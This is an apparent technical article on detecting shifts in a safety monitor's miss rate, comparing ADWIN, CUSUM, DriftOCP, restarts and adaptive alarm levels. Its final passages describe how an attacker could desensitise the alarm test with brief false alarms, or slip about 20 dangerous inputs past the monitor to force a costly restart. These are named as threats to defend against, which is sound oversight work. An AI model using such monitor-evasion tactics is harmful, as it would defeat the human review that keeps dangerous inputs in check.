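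ADWIN indicates which examples to keep, but it tests for any change in the miss rate, not only one that breaks the target. If the miss rate falls from 5% to 2%, ADWIN still discards the old examples, and the monitor's safety margin widens without making it safer. An operator could avoid this by acting only on cuts where the newer part of the window has the higher miss rate.

### Why the test needs a fixed threshold

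Vishwakarma and colleagues use a test based on their sliding window. It declares a change when

(estimated miss rate at the latest threshold) − ψ > α

where ψ is the safety margin and α the target. The test looks reasonable, since it asks whether the miss rate is above the target by more than sampling error can explain. But their algorithm chose the latest threshold one round earlier by requiring the estimate *plus* the margin to be at most α. To raise an alarm, the estimate would have to rise by more than 2ψ in a single round.

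With a 5,000-example window and an audit rate of 20%, 2ψ is about 3 percentage points, while one new audited miss raises the estimate by only 0.1 points. If the monitor updates its threshold every round, as the published algorithm does, the test can't fire no matter how large the shift is, because the monitor raises its threshold when the estimate begins to rise, which brings the estimate back down.

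Vishwakarma and colleagues nevertheless report detection times, which were shorter for smaller windows. Their experiments must therefore have used some variant of the printed rule, perhaps one whose threshold stayed fixed for a while. The paper refers readers to its appendix for details of the test, but the appendix doesn't give any.

Holding the threshold fixed lets misses accumulate, but this test can still be slow. Suppose the operator freezes the threshold just before the jump in the running example, and reviewers label everything. With a window of 10,000, the estimate passes the alarm limit of 6.0% after about 7,300 new relevant examples, or 36,000 rounds. With a window of 5,000, the wider margin raises the limit to 6.4%, but the estimate reaches only 6.1% even when the window contains only new examples, so an alarm would depend on chance variation. CUSUM does better because it doesn't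 average the new results with thousands of old ones.

The test can use a different threshold from the one that decides which inputs go to review. The operator can fix a reference threshold for the test and record whether each labelled relevant example scored above it, while the monitor keeps updating its working threshold. If the working threshold rises above the reference, reviewers see every input that scores between the two, so the test gets more complete data than audits alone would provide.

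### Rounds of growing length

DriftOCP, the method of Liang and colleagues, divides the relevant inputs into rounds that triple in length: 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. At the start of each round, it sets the threshold to the quantile of the previous round's scores and keeps it fixed until the round ends.

After each input, it looks back over the current round. For every possible starting point j, it takes the results from j to the present and calculates

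|misses − α × length| / √length

If this exceeds the alarm level h for any starting point, the method declares a change and starts again with a round of three. It checks many starting points because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the monitor misses too few inputs for a while and then too many, the total since the start of the round may look normal even though the recent part doesn't.

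This design limits regret, the accumulated distance between the true miss rate and the target. Suppose N changes divide T relevant inputs into N + 1 stable stretches. After n examples, an estimated quantile is off by about 1/√n, so learning the threshold over a stretch of length L adds about √L to the regret. Over N + 1 equal stretches, the total is about √((N + 1)T). An undetected change can't add much more, because until an alarm is raised, the number of observed misses in any L consecutive inputs in the round is within h√L of the number expected at the target rate.

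This is the best possible rate mentioned earlier. DriftOCP achieves it, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing N or T. With T = 20,000 and N = 1, the formula gives 200, while the rate for the best fixed window, N^(1/3) × T^(2/3), gives about 740. Both figures leave out constants, which can easily reverse the comparison.

The theoretical alarm level is 24√log(4τ), where τ is the position of the round's first input. In the running example, the jump comes at relevant input 10,000, shortly after the start of a round of 19,683 relevant inputs, and the level for that round is about 78. Even if the monitor missed every dangerous input after the jump, an alarm would require nearly 6,800 misses. For a rise to 8.2%, an alarm would require about six million relevant inputs. The threshold would therefore not change until the end of the round, nearly 98,000 rounds of the simulation after the jump.

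In their experiments, Liang and colleagues set the level to 4 and required at least ten results in each comparison. With a 5% target, this level detects a rise to 60% after about 53 relevant inputs, compared with ten for CUSUM, but a rise to 8.2% takes about 16,000. The level is 18 standard errors, so it could be lowered. Detecting the running example's jump in 1,300 inputs would require a level of about 1.1, but two misses in a row already exceed that, at 1.3. The operator would therefore have to ignore short stretches or use a higher level for them.

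The experiments used prediction intervals with a 10% error target and four simulated streams of 10,000 steps. In one stream, the noise's standard deviation jumped from 0.5 to 2 at step 4,000 and to 3.5 at step 7,000. The other three had a steadily moving mean, steadily growing noise or no change. Liang and colleagues compared DriftOCP with the previous section's step rule, which they ran with three fixed step sizes and two shrinking ones. The best step size differed between streams, but DriftOCP's regret was comparable to that of the best step size in each.

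The noise jumps were large. If we ignore the prediction model's own errors, the first jump raises the error rate from 10% to about 68%, which a detector with an alarm level of 4 detects after about 50 steps. The experiments are therefore good evidence that restarting works after severe shifts, but they don't test shifts as small as the running example's.

A second version of DriftOCP handles models that keep learning during deployment. It trains the model on all past data, including data from before a change, but calculates the threshold from the latest round only. In simulations with two abrupt changes in the inputs, this version had the narrowest intervals of the three tested, with coverage close to 90%. This suggests that a monitor that retrains its scoring function should keep old dangerous inputs as training data after an alarm, even though they are no longer suitable for setting the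 threshold.

DriftOCP is unsuitable for a safety monitor without changes, because it raises an alarm when the miss rate is too low as well as when it is too high, and it aims for the target with no safety margin. After an alarm, it keeps the old threshold for three relevant inputs and then sets a new one from their scores. If it uses the highest score, the miss rate averages 25% over the next nine inputs and 10% over the following 27. These rounds are short, so they add only about eight misses in the first 360 inputs, but a safety team would probably prefer to flag everything until it has more examples.

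### What a restart costs

In the restart experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues, the monitor empties its window after an alarm and raises the threshold to its maximum. The miss rate and the pass rate immediately drop to zero, then rise gradually as new examples arrive.

They compared windows of 5,000 and 10,000 relevant examples with no window. The monitor without a window took longest to detect the change, so its pass rate was the last to recover. The monitor with the 5,000-example window detected the change sooner, but its safety margin stayed too wide for it to reach the best pass rate. They considered the 10,000-example window a good compromise.

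This is weak evidence for that particular length, because they ran each setting ten times but show only the run with the median detection time, and the shift was the same each time. The compromise is also partly a result of using the same window to detect changes and to set the threshold. An operator who has a separate test for changes can set the threshold from all the data since the last restart.

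The next table compares a restarting monitor with the earlier ones. All three have seen 10,000 relevant examples before the jump, and reviewers label every input. The restarting monitor keeps its threshold fixed until a CUSUM test raises an alarm. The test is tuned to the smaller jump and has an alarm level of 11.5.

| Monitor | Needless reviews per 1,000 inputs before the jump | Extra misses if the mean rises to −5 | Extra misses if the mean rises to 10 |
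|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative estimate | 16 | 120 | 2,400 |
| Window of 5,000 | 25 | 9 | 550 |
| Cumulative estimate with restart | 16 | 25 | 22 |

The restarting monitor does worse than the sliding window after the small jump, because the window's wider margin absorbs much of the jump and its threshold starts to adjust immediately. After the large jump, the restarting monitor stops missing dangerous inputs once about 23 of them have arrived, while the window still contains thousands of old examples.

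This advantage shrinks when reviewers audit only one in five of the passed inputs. The restarting monitor then has about 120 extra misses after the small jump, which is no better than never restarting, and about 110 after the large one.

A restart also adds work for the reviewers. In the running example, the monitor flags everything until it has about 330 relevant examples, which takes around 1,650 rounds, and its margin stays wider than before for thousands of rounds afterwards. A restart after a false alarm therefore causes about 2,000 needless reviews, more than half of them before the first usable threshold. With one false alarm per 100,000 relevant examples, this averages only about four needless reviews per 1,000 inputs, but the reviewers have to do most of the reviews from each false alarm within a few hours.

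When dangerous inputs are rare, flagging everything is impractical. The earlier stream has ten relevant inputs among 10,000 a day, so collecting 330 of them takes 33 days, and reviewers would have to label 330,000 inputs after every alarm.

Each restart also weakens the overall guarantee, because the safety margin has a small probability δ of failing for each fresh start. The total risk is bounded only by the sum of these probabilities, so if δ is 20%, as in the published experiments, the bound reaches 100% after five restarts. An operator who expects many restarts can allow half of the total δ for the first start, a quarter for the second and so on, but this makes the margins slightly wider.

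### How much new data is enough

After an alarm, the operator can sometimes keep some of the examples already collected. The last time CUSUM's total was at zero is an estimate of when the change happened, so most of the examples collected since then should come from after the change. There are about 1,500 of these after the small jump, enough to immediately set a threshold that passes 75% of normal inputs, but only about 23 after the large jump, so the monitor has to start almost from scratch.

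Keeping these examples slightly weakens the proof, because they aren't an ordinary sample. They contain unusually many misses, which is why the alarm went off, and this tends to make the new threshold too strict. Estimating the change point too early has the opposite effect, because it adds old examples with low scores.

Retraining a model after a change raises a similar question, but there is no simple formula for how much data a model needs. Fujiwara and colleagues propose a test, CALIPER, that estimates the amount without retraining the model or using labels. It applies to streams in which the next observation depends on the current one, such as readings from a machine.

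1. After an alarm, it collects the new observations and predicts each one from earlier moments when the stream was in a similar state.
2. It repeats each prediction with several settings of a parameter that controls how strongly the closest matches count.
3. It checks that the strictest setting still has enough close matches to work with.
4. It adds up the prediction errors for each setting. When giving more weight to close matches no longer increases the total error at any step from one setting to the next, it signals that there is enough data to retrain.

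Fujiwara and colleagues tested CALIPER on motion capture, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic systems. They compared it with retraining on a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 observations after each alarm. The best fixed size varied a lot. For one type of neural network, 512 worked best on the chemical plant and worst on motion capture. CALIPER's choices were usually close to the best fixed size. Retraining tended to beat continuous small updates, although a Transformer did slightly better with the updates on the car data.

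CALIPER probably can't help a monitor that screens prompts from unrelated users, because one prompt is little help in predicting the next. It also doesn't address the threshold, whose safety margin already shows how many examples are enough for a given pass rate. It could be useful for retraining a scoring function on sensor data, where each reading depends on the last.

### Alarm levels that adapt

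All these tests require the operator to choose an alarm level. In *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that no fixed level gives the best accuracy for every dataset, model and way of adapting. They also prove that even perfect detection may not maximise accuracy, since a model that adapts to a trivial change can lose useful knowledge.

Their third theorem is that the best changing level is at least as good as the best fixed one. This is true almost by definition, because a level that never changes is one of the options. The theorem compares choices made with full knowledge of the stream, so evidence that an algorithm can find a better level while the stream is running has to come from the experiments.

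Their algorithm treats each alarm as a question about timing and runs three models side by side for a while.

- One adapts to the previous batch of data, as if the alarm had come too late. If it is the most accurate, the algorithm makes the detector more sensitive.
- One adapts to the current batch. If it wins, the alarm level stays the same.
- One doesn't adapt at all, as if the alarm had been false. If it wins, the algorithm raises the alarm level to just above the value that set off the alarm.

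On a dataset of airline flights, one standard detector raised 36 alarms, and the model's accuracy was 48.6%. With the adaptive level, it raised three alarms and accuracy was 58.3%. Most of the other gains were smaller, often about one percentage point, and some results got worse. With another detector on the same data, accuracy fell from 55.6% to 52.2% when the model learned only after alarms.

A monitor could compare three thresholds in the same way. It could use the strictest one to decide which inputs go to review, so that reviewers also label most of the inputs the other two would have missed. But it takes hundreds or thousands of relevant examples to tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 8%, so a short comparison would often choose the wrong threshold. Raising the alarm level after apparent false alarms also creates a security risk, because an attacker could cause several brief alarms to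 make the test less sensitive before the real attack. The operator can prevent this by setting a maximum alarm level.

### What to do until the new threshold is ready

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) discusses how to monitor deployed language models for abrupt changes, which can come from a model update or a new refusal policy as well as from users. Xie lists several responses to an alarm, including recalibration, a fallback system, audits, human review and suspending a feature. The paper reports no experiments comparing them, but its running example gives an idea of what some of them would require.

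A temporary stricter threshold requires much less work than flagging everything. With a threshold of 3.58, for example, the monitor misses at most 5% of dangerous inputs even if their mean score has risen to −3. After the jump to −5, it flags about 450 inputs per 1,000 instead of all of them. But it misses 95% of dangerous inputs if their mean score has risen to 10. The operator can choose between the two options based on how quickly the alarm came. An alarm after thousands of relevant examples suggests a small shift, for which a moderately strict threshold is probably enough. If the alarm comes after 20 misses in a row, the operator should flag everything or suspend the affected feature.

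Extra audits are most useful before the alarm. The operator can set a warning level below the alarm threshold and ask reviewers to audit every passed input while the total is above that level. After the jump in the running example, CUSUM's total then rises more than four times as fast per relevant example as it does with a 20% audit rate. If the warning was false, the total soon falls again and the operator can return the audit rate to normal.

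An operator who prefers a simpler test can use a short window for alarms and a long one for the threshold. In the running example, the cumulative monitor normally misses 4.0%. The operator fixes a reference threshold and counts how many of the latest 500 relevant examples scored above it, which is usually 20. By a rough calculation, raising an alarm at 37 gives about one false alarm per 130,000 relevant examples. If reviewers see every miss, this test usually detects the small jump within 1,000 relevant examples and detects the jump to 10 after about 18 examples. The short window doesn't affect the safety margin, because the monitor still computes its threshold from the long one.

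The operator also needs to plan for alarms that someone causes on purpose. An attacker who gets about 20 dangerous inputs past the monitor can trigger a restart, and the reviewers then receive far more inputs than usual. If they can't keep up, the system should hold or refuse the unreviewed inputs instead of letting them through.
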